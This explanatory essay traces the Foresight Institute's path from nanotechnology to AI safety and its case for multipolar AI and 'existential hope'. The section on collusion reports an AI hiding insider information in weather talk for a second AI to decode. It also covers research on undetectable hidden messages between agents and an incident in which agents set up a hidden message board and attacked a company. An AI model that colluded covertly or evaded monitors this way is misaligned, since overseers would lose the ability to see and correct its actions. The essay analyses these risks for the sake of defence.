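# The Foresight Institute on AI safety and existential hope: its talks, podcasts and grants

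## How a nanotechnology institute came to work on AI safety

The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that promotes emerging technologies, including nanotechnology, biotechnology, neurotechnology and artificial intelligence. It awards prizes and grants, runs conferences and a fellowship, and publishes talks and interviews. According to its *About* page, Christine Peterson and the engineer Eric Drexler founded it in 1986. Other accounts list a third founder, James C. Bennett, who still sits on the board. Many of the early members came from the L5 Society, a group that campaigned for settlements in space, and wanted a smaller organisation more focused on nanotechnology.

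Much of the institute's work is now about AI. Its main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. Many researchers think AGI could pose an existential risk, which is the chance of an event that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. Foresight came to this subject gradually, through molecular machines and computer security.

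### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler meant something more ambitious by "nanotechnology" than most people mean by it now. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, a few atoms across. Drexler proposed machines of about that size, called assemblers, that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded as planned. With enough assemblers, a factory could build almost any chemically stable object. He was inspired partly by a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman. Drexler first argued in print in 1981 that engineers should be able to build machines that link molecules according to instructions, because the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, already does this. His book *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to the general public in 1986.

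The Foresight Institute's *1989*, an anniversary history, divides the vision of nanotechnology into two ideas. People would learn to observe and build at the molecular scale, and the machines they built would then build more machines. Self-copying was both the frightening part and the source of the promised economic revolution, since a factory that makes factories can grow very quickly.

The first conference on nanotechnology took place on 27–29 October 1989. The Loma Prieta earthquake had hit the Bay Area ten days earlier, so the organisers had to move the sessions from Stanford to a hotel in Palo Alto. The 150 invited participants included people from MIT, IBM, Bell Labs and DuPont, and a delegation from Japan. Some of them had working results. John Foster of IBM showed that he could pin individual molecules to a surface, and Tracy Handel of DuPont presented a new protein designed by chemists.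 Drexler had only a design for an assembler, which would place molecules with a typical error below 0.04 nanometres, a fraction of the width of an atom. The programme also covered the dangers. Ralph Merkle spoke on how to control self-replicating systems, and Arthur Kantrowitz argued that governments should leave the research open instead of classifying it, an argument much like the one people now have about AI.

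In 1991, with money from the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, Foresight set up an offshoot for technical work, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. In 1993, Foresight began awarding the Feynman Prize in Nanotechnology, at first every second year. Since 1997 it has awarded two prizes a year, one for theory and one for experiment. It also offers a $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize to whoever first builds both a nanoscale robotic arm with precise control and a nanoscale device that adds 8-bit numbers.

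By the end of the 1990s the conference had become respectable. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) called the November 1998 meeting, with the Nobel-winning physicist Steven Chu as keynote speaker, "a raging success". The article also asked whether actual nanoscience was moving so fast that it would leave Drexler behind.

### Smalley, the money and the "giggle factor"

The best-known attack on Drexler came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley argued that assemblers could never work. Every nearby atom affects a chemical reaction, so an assembler would have to control many atoms at once with many tiny arms. Those arms would themselves be made of atoms, which would make them too thick to fit into the space. Smalley called this the "fat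 fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would stick to the arm that carried it and often could not be released in the right spot.

Drexler replied later that year with several co-authors, including Merkle and the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. They wrote that many reactions involve only two reactants, and that a machine can fix one in place and hold the other with a single "finger". They accepted that sticking would spoil some reactions but saw no reason to think it would spoil all of them. Their best argument again relied on the ribosome, which builds proteins without trouble from fat or sticky fingers. They concluded from this that these obstacles cannot be fundamental.

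Drexler and Smalley had their last exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley conceded that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said such machinery works in water and biology cannot make steel or crystalline silicon, and he asked what chemistry could do the same job without water. Drexler replied that mechanical positioning alone could guide the reactions, citing calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Smalley answered that Drexler was living in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them.

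Smalley's claim that assemblers are impossible looks too strong, given what he conceded about the ribosome. But his question about chemistry outside water was a good one, and Drexler could answer it only with theory. More than twenty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

The US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and spent mostly on materials science and nanoscale devices. The historian W. Patrick McCray estimated that federal spending would come close to $25 billion by the end of the Obama presidency. James Lewis, who quotes the figure in the Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology*, adds that the overwhelming majority went to research that fit mainstream science's idea of the field. By the time the institute renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute in May 2005, the journalist Ed Regis had described Drexler in *Wired*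 as pushed to the margins of the field he helped to start. The institute took its old name back in June 2009.

Some scientists wanted nothing to do with Drexler and the futurists around Foresight. The Stanford biophysicist Steven Block thought the group had taken too much from science fiction, and that nanoscience had to get away from this "giggle factor" to be taken seriously.

Foresight answers the charge of science fiction with its list of prizewinners. David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer, won a Feynman Prize in 2004 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Fraser Stoddart, who built molecular machines, won the same two prizes in 2007 and 2016. The Foresight Institute therefore claims a record of supporting Nobel laureates "decades before their acclaim". That is accurate for Baker but generous for Stoddart, whose Nobel came nine years after his Feynman Prize. These are also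 the best two cases out of more than fifty prizes, and a prize rewards work already done, so the record is better evidence that Foresight recognized good research than that it usefully supported it. The record also doesn't show that the assembler could work, since Baker's proteins are the kind of water-based machinery that Smalley had already agreed could do precise chemistry. Still, Foresight did pick out first-rate chemists when some of their colleagues found it embarrassing, which is some evidence against the charge.

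### The turn to AI

The founders were interested in AI from the start. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines, in which Drexler expected AI systems to take over much of engineering design and so speed up progress in every other technology, including molecular machines. The Foresight Institute's *40 Years of Foresight* lists machine intelligence, nanotechnology, life extension and brain-computer interfaces as the subjects the group took seriously in 1986, when most people considered them science fiction.

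The institute next turned to computer security, and in late 1997 it was holding weekly meetings on the subject at its office in Los Altos. According to the Foresight Institute's *1998*, the reasoning was that neither nanotechnology nor AI could be safe in the long run if the underlying software was insecure, and that freely shared source code might help. People called such code "free software", but newcomers kept assuming that "free" referred to the price, so Peterson came up with the term "open source". She tried it out on Drexler, the programmer Todd Anderson and Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist who later did much to shape Foresight's views on AI.

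Peterson was not a programmer and doubted that a room full of programmers would accept a new term from her. So at a meeting at the company VA Research on 5 February 1998, Anderson slipped "open source" into a remark about something else. A few minutes later another person used it, apparently without noticing. Eric Raymond, a software developer at the meeting, took the term to the press, and Netscape had adopted it by the end of the month. Raymond's *The Origins of 'Open Source'* instead dates the meeting to 3 February and credits the group with the term. Peterson gives her account in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, and Raymond updated his after Anderson explained where the phrase came from.

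Hall, who had argued against Smalley in work co-written with Drexler, became president of Foresight in 2009. He had published *Beyond AI*, a book on the ethics of intelligent machines, in 2007. The institute announced its next conference in *Foresight 2010*, and the theme was the "synergy" of molecular manufacturing and AGI. The institute dropped "Nanotech" from its name the same year, and the two may be connected.

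Foresight began steady work on AI under Allison Duettmann, who had studied the philosophy of AI at the London School of Economics. According to the Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann* page, she joined in 2015 and was president and chief executive until October 2026. She is now on the board, and Peterson is interim president. On 10 August 2017, Foresight held its first strategy workshop on AGI. The 22 participants came from Google Brain, OpenAI and the main research groups on AI risk, as well as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Internet Archive, which had more to do with open source than with AI.

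Duettmann (2017) wrote up the results in *Artificial General Intelligence*. Participants' guesses about when AGI would arrive ranged from zero to 80 years. The guesses of zero came from a dispute over definitions. On one view, human civilisation, with its people and machines, is already a superintelligence, and on another, some primitive AGI already existed. Many participants thought there was a substantial chance that AGI would arrive in less than 25 years, and the group took even five to ten years seriously. They had arguments both for speeding AGI up and for delaying it. One argument for speeding it up was that hardware keeps improving, so an AGI that arrives later would have more computing power to improve itself, and people would have less time to intervene. The white paper concentrates on three areas of risk, and puts flaws in computer security ahead of great-power rivalry and near-term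 problems such as autonomous weapons.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper from the same year, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann explain why security mattered so much to them. They argue that a world that could withstand an attack with advanced nanotechnology could also withstand a biological one, because biotechnology uses only the kinds of molecular machine that nature happened to find. In the same way, today's cyberattacks are a small part of what an AGI could do. Even if the first AGI stays locked in a perfect box, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and sooner or later somebody will build another and release it. After that, only the rules that other computer systems enforce will hold it back, and those rules are no stronger than the systems. A world safe against AGI would therefore have to be safe against cyberattack already.

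This argument that secure computers are necessary is hard to fault. It is less useful for judging how much protection they would give, because an AGI that could talk a person into handing over a password would not need a flaw in the software.

Peterson and colleagues also warn against centralised solutions, a theme that runs through most of what Foresight has since published on AI. Writers on AGI use "singleton" for a single AI, government or other body that holds decisive power over the world. In a "multipolar" world, many AI systems, people and institutions hold power and none dominates. Duettmann argued, in a post that Foresight sent out in its newsletter, that researchers had paid too little attention to multipolar outcomes. Yet Peterson and colleagues also revive Drexler's 1986 proposal for an "active shield", a network of automatic monitors that would detect nanotechnology attacks,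 watch one another, and act at once against any monitor that malfunctioned. They want the design to be open and decentralised, but they also say that the shield would hold "an effective monopoly of force", which sounds a lot like a singleton.

The workshop became a yearly event. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues (2019) report in *Artificial General Intelligence* that the 2018 meeting dealt with coordination, especially between the United States and China, and that the meeting on 20 June 2019 was about finding practical ways to cooperate. Security people still attended, and participants in one 2019 session concluded that designers must build in "least privilege" from the beginning, giving each program only the permissions its task requires. Another session introduced the ideas that Peterson, Miller and Duettmann later published in their book *Gaming the Future*.

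From 2020, when the pandemic moved Foresight's programmes online, its work shifted further towards security and cryptography. Its podcast started in 2021 with *What's Foresight?*, which lists the institute's focus areas as nanotechnology, biotechnology, and "computer science and crypto commerce for intelligent cooperation". AI became a focus area of its own in 2023, when Foresight announced grants of $1–1.2 million a year for AI safety work that it considered under-explored, in neurotechnology, computer security and the study of many interacting AI systems. In May 2024 it held a workshop on AGI whose title also named cryptography, security and multipolar scenarios.

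The same taste for early and unfashionable technology led Foresight to assemblers in 1986. Its record as a guide to where money should go is mixed, since it led Foresight to Baker twenty years early but also to assemblers, which nobody has managed to build.

Foresight's YouTube channel, which opened in 2016, has recordings of talks, usually with the slides. Foresight also holds more than 40 online seminars a year, where researchers present current work to a small group. Its two podcast feeds are Foresight Institute Radio, which carries talks from conferences and seminars, and The Existential Hope Podcast, which carries long interviews. At its main conferences, the Vision Weekends, scientists, entrepreneurs and funders discuss the long-term future. Foresight runs a one-year fellowship for people early in their careers. Its grants pay for projects that use AI to advance science and safety,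 and some recipients also get office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin called AI Nodes.

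## The case for many cooperating AI systems instead of one

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson give the fullest defence of Foresight's preference for a multipolar world in a book they published on Substack in 2022. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), a simplified version for the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument, which runs from ethics through economics to computer security.

People want different things, and philosophers have never settled whose values are right. Some future minds will be artificial, and what they want may seem very alien. The case for many cooperating AI systems therefore relies on a rule that serves many goals without ranking them, which is voluntary cooperation, meaning interaction that each party is free to refuse. People seldom agree to a deal unless they expect to gain from it, so voluntary deals tend to be Pareto-preferred: they make at least one party better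 off and none worse off.

The authors offer this as a rule of thumb, and it has exceptions. A sale can benefit both a factory and its customers but harm neighbours who breathe the factory's smoke. People also refuse to bargain over some things. *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, by Duettmann and King, summarises a 2022 talk in which the economist Robin Hanson warned that anyone trying to change something like democracy, family or religion will run into people who hold it sacred.

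Over thousands of years people developed institutions such as prices, property and contracts, which let them act on knowledge that other people hold. When a copper mine closes, the price of copper rises and builders use less of it, even if they never hear of the mine. The authors conclude that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence. They also think it is roughly aligned with human interests, because it relies more and more on consent.

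They see two threats to this arrangement. Cheap and powerful technology could let small groups do enormous damage, and a government that took enough power to prevent this could become a tyranny. They propose to counter both with secure computers and with monitoring systems that check one another. They then want to bring AI systems under the same rules as people. The Foresight Institute's chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, takes the US Constitution as its model. The framers cared more about avoiding tyranny than about designing the best possible government, so they gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against one another. Many specialised AIs would likewise hold one another in check, and each would be too small to do without the rules.

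If this works, the authors write, "we need not worry about their goal structure". An AI that wants more resources is harmless as long as it can get them only by offering others something they want. The claim is bold because much of AI safety research is about alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match human interests.

### A trade, and the same trade without boundaries

An example shows what the claim depends on. Ana owns a bicycle worth $40 to her and $100 to Ben. If Ben buys it for $70, each of them gains $30. But if Ben is strong enough to take it, he can gain $100 while Ana loses $40.

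| What happens | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | $0 |
| Ben buys the bicycle for $70 | +$30 | +$30 |
| Ben takes the bicycle | −$40 | +$100 |
| Ben threatens to take it, then "buys" it for $1 | −$39 | +$99 |

The total gain is $60 in every row except the first, so we can't tell a purchase from a theft by the total. Only the purchase at $70 is Pareto-preferred. In the last row, Ana agrees to the deal because a dollar is better than nothing, but she ends up worse off than if she had never met Ben. Her consent is evidence of a good deal only if she could have refused and kept the bicycle.

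If there are police who catch Ben with probability *p*, return the bicycle and fine him $100, taking the bicycle is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*, dollars on average. When *p* is above 0.35, that is less than the $30 he would gain by buying it. The trade can then go ahead even if Ben isn't a good person and doesn't care about Ana. Proponents of many cooperating AI systems hope AI systems will cooperate for the same reason. But the result depends entirely on the police. If Ben can outrun or overpower them, the outcome is again the one in the third row.

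### Software locks and agreed boundaries

For AI systems, many of the boundaries would be in software, and existing software boundaries are poor. In *Intelligent Cooperation Intro* (Miller, Peterson and Duettmann), the opening seminar of Foresight's group on the subject, Miller called the world's software infrastructure "insecurable". He said that engineers have known how to build secure systems since the 1970s, but that the market rewards only functionality. At the 2022 workshop he added that human effort still limited how many security flaws attackers exploit, but that AI was already changing this.

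The preferred example of a better design is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Under seL4, a program can use a region of memory or contact another component only if it holds a "capability", a kind of token for that particular object. An attacker who breaks into one component therefore gets only the tokens that component held. A mathematical proof shows that seL4 keeps components apart in this way, and systems built on it withstood an attack exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

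A proof is attractive because it doesn't get weaker as the attacker gets cleverer. In the example, Ben's chance of success stays low however intelligent he becomes. But the proof covers only the kernel, so it doesn't rule out an attack through a faulty chip underneath or through the person with the password.

A second source for the idea of boundaries is the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, a 2026 call for grant proposals, recommends his idea as a foundation for cooperation between very different minds. Cells have membranes, and people and communities have boundaries too. Critch suggests that agents could agree on which boundaries to respect, which is easier than combining everybody's preferences into one goal. These boundaries could serve as Schelling points, which are solutions people choose because they expect others to choose them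 too. Every party would then have a protected fallback, like Ana's right to say no and keep her bicycle.

This helps parties of similar strength who would all prefer to avoid a fight, because they then know where the line is. It gives a much stronger party no reason to stay behind the line, so it cannot replace enforcement. Foresight has funded a workshop on the idea and is still asking for people to formalise and test it.

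Developers would also have to watch one another. In *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?*, a 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Duettmann described a version of the "regulatory markets" proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who has given a seminar to Foresight's group. Developers would agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to build. Each would then use cryptography to prove that its models met the agreed standards, without revealing the models. The host asked how a developer could prove that it had no other training run in the background. Duettmann agreed that this is an unsolved technical problem, but said that imperfect monitoring could still build some trust. That is probably true, but such an agreement most needs to rule out secret training runs.

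### One power or many

Duettmann restated the case in a 2025 essay, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. She concludes only that a multipolar future "might very well turn out to be the lesser evil".

She acknowledges four risks. Many more people could get hold of AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks. One AI or another might always be attempting a takeover. Societies could get stuck in "multipolar traps", where each party follows its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. And the United States might waste a temporary lead it could have used to spread Enlightenment values worldwide.

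She lists more dangers for a single power, which could permanently lock in one set of values or stagnate as large institutions do. Ruthless people would compete to run it. Attackers would have one target, and fewer outsiders would be looking for signs that its AI was deceiving it. She also points out that when one body held all the power in the past, the result was often totalitarian.

Comparing the two lists doesn't settle much because their items differ so much in severity. An engineered pandemic, for example, would be worse than a stagnant bureaucracy. Permanent bad values might be as bad as either, and the risk of them is her strongest argument against a singleton.

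She also makes a good argument that trying to build a benevolent singleton could provoke a war. If a country with nuclear weapons believed that a rival's AI project was about to take over the world, it would have a reason to attack first, even if the project was never going to work. A plan for a singleton therefore has to survive the period when other governments can see it coming. However, a close race between many AI projects could cause the same panic, since any of the leaders might seem about to win. Multipolarity removes this danger only if everyone believes that no project can win.

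The podcast host proposed a compromise in which companies would develop AI in different ways under different national laws, and one international body would have power over only a few extreme risks, such as new weapons or AI systems that improve themselves. Duettmann replied that such a body would attract power-seekers, gradually expand its powers, and give anyone who wanted to extort the whole system an obvious target. She asked whether it would need surveillance everywhere. The host thought it might be enough to watch the largest training facilities, and said that the alternative could be human extinction. Duettmann did not dismiss this, and admitted that it is easier to criticize a proposal than to come up with one.

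Lisa Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a similar difficulty at Foresight's May 2024 workshop. MIRI doubts that anyone will solve alignment before AGI arrives and wants regulation to buy time. According to Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI:Cryptography, Security, and Multipolar Scenarios Workshop* (2024), Thiergart expected a multipolar world to have more varied defences and perhaps faster innovation. But its governments would write different rules, so it would need more international coordination to avoid an arms race or a race to the bottom. That coordination may require some fairly central institutions, even if AI is decentralised.

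### A far stronger AI need not trade

People trade with one another partly because nobody is strong enough to take everything. Humans are strong enough to take everything from orangutans, and human markets have not helped orangutans. Orangutans can do things that people can't, but this has not given them a place in the economy. A superintelligent AI might have as little use for people.

The authors reply with the theory of comparative advantage. Even someone who is better at everything gains by specialising and buying the rest from others, so advanced AIs might still do better by trading with people. The theory is correct, but it shows only that trading is better than leaving each other alone, not that it is better than stealing. Ben gains $30 by buying the bicycle and $100 by stealing it, and comparative advantage doesn't change what he gains by stealing. It also doesn't guarantee people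 a good price for their work. An AI might pay them something and still outbid them for the land and energy they need to live.

The authors' better reply is that people treated animals so badly because no voluntary framework existed between the species, whereas people can set boundaries for AIs before the AIs become powerful. Other AIs could then help enforce those boundaries. An AI may be stronger than any one of its rivals without being stronger than all of them together, and weaker players in a contest usually gang up on the leader.

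Whether several AI systems get the chance to cooperate depends on how fast the leading one improves. Suppose it is three months ahead. If its abilities double every week, it will be thousands of times more capable by the time the next one reaches its current level. If they double every six months, the gap will be modest. Training a new model still takes months, and new chips and power stations take longer, which is a reason to expect several powerful AIs instead of one. But AI is doing a growing share of AI research, so the pace could change.

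A balance of power between AIs would not necessarily protect people. A coalition has good reason to defend members who contribute to it, but may have less reason to defend people who don't. The great powers of Europe spent centuries preventing any one of them from dominating the rest, but this did little to protect the people they colonised.

Consent is also a less reliable safeguard when one side understands much more than the other. People already accept loans and subscriptions that harm them. A much cleverer AI could offer deals that people would gladly accept and later regret, without breaking any rules. Duettmann hopes that each person will have an AI "fiduciary", an assistant that finds, negotiates and enforces deals on that person's behalf. This could help a great deal, but only if the assistant understands what is good for its owner and aims to achieve it. Ensuring that it does is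 part of the alignment problem, so the proposal cannot ignore AI goals.

### Losing influence one deal at a time

The hardest objection comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI stealing anything or seizing power. (Duvenaud has also been a guest on Foresight's podcast.) Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to keep people satisfied weakens. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states. The losses also reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it to change the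 laws.

Every step on the way could be voluntary. If a company replaces its accountants with a cheaper AI, both the company and the AI's supplier gain. The accountants lose their jobs, but nobody has crossed a boundary or broken a contract. This bears on the central argument of *Gaming the Future*, which describes civilisation as a superintelligence aligned with human interests and proposes adding AIs to it. Civilisation may be aligned with human interests *because* humans do the work, in which case adding AIs could remove the cause of the alignment.

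Duettmann finds part of an answer in Drexler's idea that automation could make the world so much richer that even a mediocre deal would bring an enormous gain. Powerful parties would then have less reason to fight over shares, but this would not give anything to people who have nothing left to sell. Voluntary exchange protects what people own, and that protection may be worth very little to somebody who owns only the ability to work.

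Her other answer is to help people keep up, with AI assistants and eventually with neurotechnology. When the podcast host asked whether AIs should have to slow down so humans could stay involved, she doubted anyone could enforce that, because those who worked faster would create more value. The disempowerment argument relies on the same competitive pressure.

Competition might also change the AIs. Those that spend some of their resources on helping people could lose out to those that spend everything on growth. A more hopeful view is that competition produced human kindness. Groups whose members cooperate tend to beat loners, and feelings such as affection and anger at cheats help hold groups together. AIs under similar pressure might develop similar values. This seems plausible among AIs that are roughly equal in power and deal with one another repeatedly. But people would be much slower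 and weaker than the AIs, so there is less reason to expect the AIs to be kind to them.

### Collusion and the attacker's advantage

The plan to have AIs check one another fails if they work together against the people they serve. The chapter treats this as a serious risk and describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI negative inside information about Microsoft, told it not to disclose this, but allowed it to talk about the weather. Asked whether to invest, it replied that clouds were appearing on the horizon. Human readers found this cryptic, but a second AI worked out the warning and changed its investment advice. The chapter also points out that no contract covers every situation. People fill the gaps with shared norms and a sense of shame, which AIs may lack.

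Christian Schroeder de Witt, an Oxford security researcher who worked on the experiment, has taken the argument further in a talk for Foresight. He argues in *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* that AIs will be able to hide messages so well that no observer could detect them even in theory, and that this undermines current approaches to security. The problem is then to design systems in which undetectable actions cannot do unacceptable damage. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) also warns that networks of AIs could quickly spread disinformation and corrupted data.

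Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a real case in which AI agents from OpenAI set up a hidden message board, shared methods and attacked another company. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. No evidence has emerged that any of them tried to report or stop the others. Anderson concludes that a group of safe AIs is not necessarily a safe group. He also warns that the agents that found the message board were probably looking for ways to cheat already, so it is unclear how far they corrupted one another.

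This counts against the idea that AIs will naturally police each other. It counts less against the case for diversity, since these agents came from a single developer. Anderson recommends monitoring each agent with an AI from a different model family, which fits Foresight's view quite well. But there is a danger that different AIs may also learn to cooperate better than people can. Critch and colleagues have studied programs that read one another's source code and can therefore check in advance whether the other will keep a promise. Duettmann would like to use such programs to help people make agreements, but she also warns in her book that AIs could use these commitments to "out-cooperate" humans. AIs that can share their thoughts directly might even agree to merge, turning a world of many AIs into a singleton.

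Attackers may also keep their advantage. They need to find only one weakness in everything a defender has to protect, and decentralised AI gives more people powerful tools. Duettmann says that civilisation has "muddled through" so far, and that nobody knows whether AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short run. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) judges that the current situation in software favours attackers and may do so for some time.

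Her main reply is that more people looking at a system will find more of its flaws, as AI companies have discovered after releasing their products. This works well for software, where a developer can release a fix within days, but much less well for biology, because nobody can patch the human immune system that quickly.

Foresight has made defence a large part of its recent meetings. Its *Workshops* page lists one on AI for democracy in Seoul on 5 July 2026 and another on secure and sovereign AI in Berlin on 18–19 July. On its *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* page for the Berlin meeting, Foresight called for AI that finds weaknesses in software and writes mathematical proofs of security by itself. The recorded talks included one by Ben Hagag on how to test the security of groups of AIs, and one by Pascal Berrang on proving that a system is safe without revealing its contents. If AI can write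 mathematical proofs of security cheaply, it would remove one of the main reasons systems like seL4 are still rare.

The remaining problem is time. Duettmann accepts that short timelines favour the few companies that can already afford enormous computing clusters, because open alternatives need years to build on one another's work. She takes some hope from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose success surprised many, and from early attempts to train models on scattered computers. But when the podcast host suggested that people might need decades to adapt to AI, she did not think they had that long.

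## The case for describing good futures as well as dangers

Dividing power among many AI systems might prevent a tyranny, but people would still have to decide what to do with the power. Foresight's second position is that people need some idea of the futures they want, and it runs a programme called Existential Hope to collect such ideas. The name comes from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), in which the Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord came across the opposite of existential risk while trying to improve its definition.

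### Hope as expected value

Defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction is simple but too narrow. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world, makes rebellion impossible, and lasts for thousands of years until a volcanic eruption kills everyone. The regime caused most of the harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers this case because it also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. But it is harder to apply to a regime that people have a slight chance of escaping. If they do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so the definition implies that no catastrophe took place, which seems odd.

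Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore use expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of this total. An existential "eucatastrophe", a word they took from J.R.R. Tolkien's essay on fairy tales, is an event that leaves the total much higher than before. The origin of life on Earth was probably an existential eucatastrophe. Existential hope is the chance of such an event.

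Suppose humanity has an even chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise gets nothing.

| Situation | Chance of the good future | Its value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| A dictatorship takes over | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Most of the danger goes away | 95% | 100 | 95 |
| People find a much better future to aim at | 50% | 190 | 95 |

The drop from 50 to 5 is an existential catastrophe, even though people may still escape. The rise to 95 is an improvement of the same size, and it can happen in two ways. In the third row, the world has become safer, but nobody has thought of a better future. A researcher who solved AI alignment would therefore bring about a eucatastrophe without describing utopia. Only the last row requires new ideas about what to aim for.

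Whether it matters more to reduce the dangers or to improve the good future depends on how dangerous the world is. If the good future is already 90% likely, removing every remaining danger raises the expected value by only a ninth, while making that future twice as good doubles it. If the good future is only 10% likely, removing the dangers could multiply the expected value by ten. So people who think AI will probably kill everyone are consistent in showing little interest in utopias.

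Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper on existential hope supports Foresight's programme less than the shared name suggests. They describe the people already pursuing existential hope as those trying to make the world well prepared for whatever obstacles come. That sounds more like making software secure than imagining life in 2100. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that catastrophe has a natural opposite but asks how useful the idea is in practice.

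### What to build

Foresight argues that people who know only what to avoid cannot choose what to build. A company could avoid bioweapons, deception and takeovers by making an app that keeps teenagers scrolling all night, or by making nothing. It needs a goal to prefer a cure for malaria to either of these.

Positive goals do seem scarce. *Positive visions for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that visions of AI's benefits have shrunk as the technology has come closer. People who expect extinction concentrate on preventing it, people in policy don't want to sound weird, and researchers have turned to the details of machine learning. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, helped organise a workshop in July 2025 on society after AGI. He says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that he hopes it made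 more people realise there is "basically no plan or positive vision out there".

Foresight's main response is *The Existential Hope Podcast*, which Duettmann hosts with her colleague Beatrice Erkers and which got its own feed in June 2025. In April 2025, Foresight released a free online course on worldbuilding, which means describing a future society in enough detail that its parts have to fit together. A student who imagines that nobody works must also decide who owns the machines and who pays for the hospitals. Foresight has also run a worldbuilding contest and a $10,000 prize for hopeful memes.

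Erkers's interview with Nathan Labenz, who hosts his own AI podcast, shows how hard it is to describe a good future. In The Cognitive Revolution's *My Positive Vision for the AI Future, from the Existential Hope Podcast*, Labenz calls a positive vision "the scarcest resource". His hopes for the near future are specific. He would like to fall asleep in a self-driving car and wake up at his grandmother's house four hours away, and he hopes everyone will get the same quality of medical advice, much as rich and poor drink the same Coca-Cola. When Erkers asks about the next hundred years, Labenz mentions curing all diseases and settling other planets, but apologizes repeatedly for not seeing that far ahead clearly.

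He is least sure about what people will do once AI can handle most office work. They might care for one another or spend a lot of time in virtual reality, but he doubts that caring jobs could absorb everyone, and expects a "rocky transition". A detailed vision of the future would be most useful here, but even he, a well-informed enthusiast, didn't have one.

### Guests who disagree

The podcast also includes concerns about where AI is heading. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes tool AI, which helps people do things, from replacement AI, which does things in their place. He argued for tool AI in the Foresight Institute's *Will AI replace us or help us thrive?* and in a guest lecture for the worldbuilding course. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*, he describes companies racing to capture people's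 attention and emotional attachment, and then to automate their work and build superintelligence. He prefers purpose-built tools under human control, with legal liability for developers, limits on access and international cooperation.

With this distinction, a developer at least knows what to build. But the line between tools and replacements is hard to draw, since a coding assistant that helps an engineer also replaces the junior colleague she no longer hires. Enforcing the distinction worldwide would also take more central authority than Duettmann is comfortable with.

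Duvenaud doubts that good tools would be enough. He argues that gradual disempowerment would follow as the economy stops depending on people and they lose influence. As he told 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A universal basic income would keep people fed, but if it were their only income, they would get ahead by lobbying the government for more, and many would in effect become full-time activists. In the Foresight Institute's *David Duvenaud on the Cruxes and Possibilities of Post AGI Futures*, he also worries that people would game such a scheme until it became absurd. If the state pays an income to every "person", one can imagine people profiting by creating cheap digital beings that meet the legal definition. Duvenaud wants institutions that protect humans even when nobody has an incentive to, and he is open to the possibility that AIs could be "worthy successors"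 to humanity.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is much more optimistic. In the Foresight Institute's *Steven Pinker On Why the Future Looks Better Than You Think*, he points to long-term improvements in violence, poverty and democracy, and blames the news and cognitive biases for people not noticing them. According to the episode notes, he also discusses what has recently got worse, including war deaths and the state of democracy, and doesn't think progress is automatic.

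Pinker's evidence about the past is good, but it comes mostly from two or three centuries in which governments and companies needed healthy, educated people. Duvenaud argues that this need may end. He accepts that living standards have risen, so evidence of that rise doesn't rebut his argument. On AI, Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. That is true, but an AI could push people aside in pursuit of almost any goal, and in Duvenaud's scenario it doesn't need to want power.

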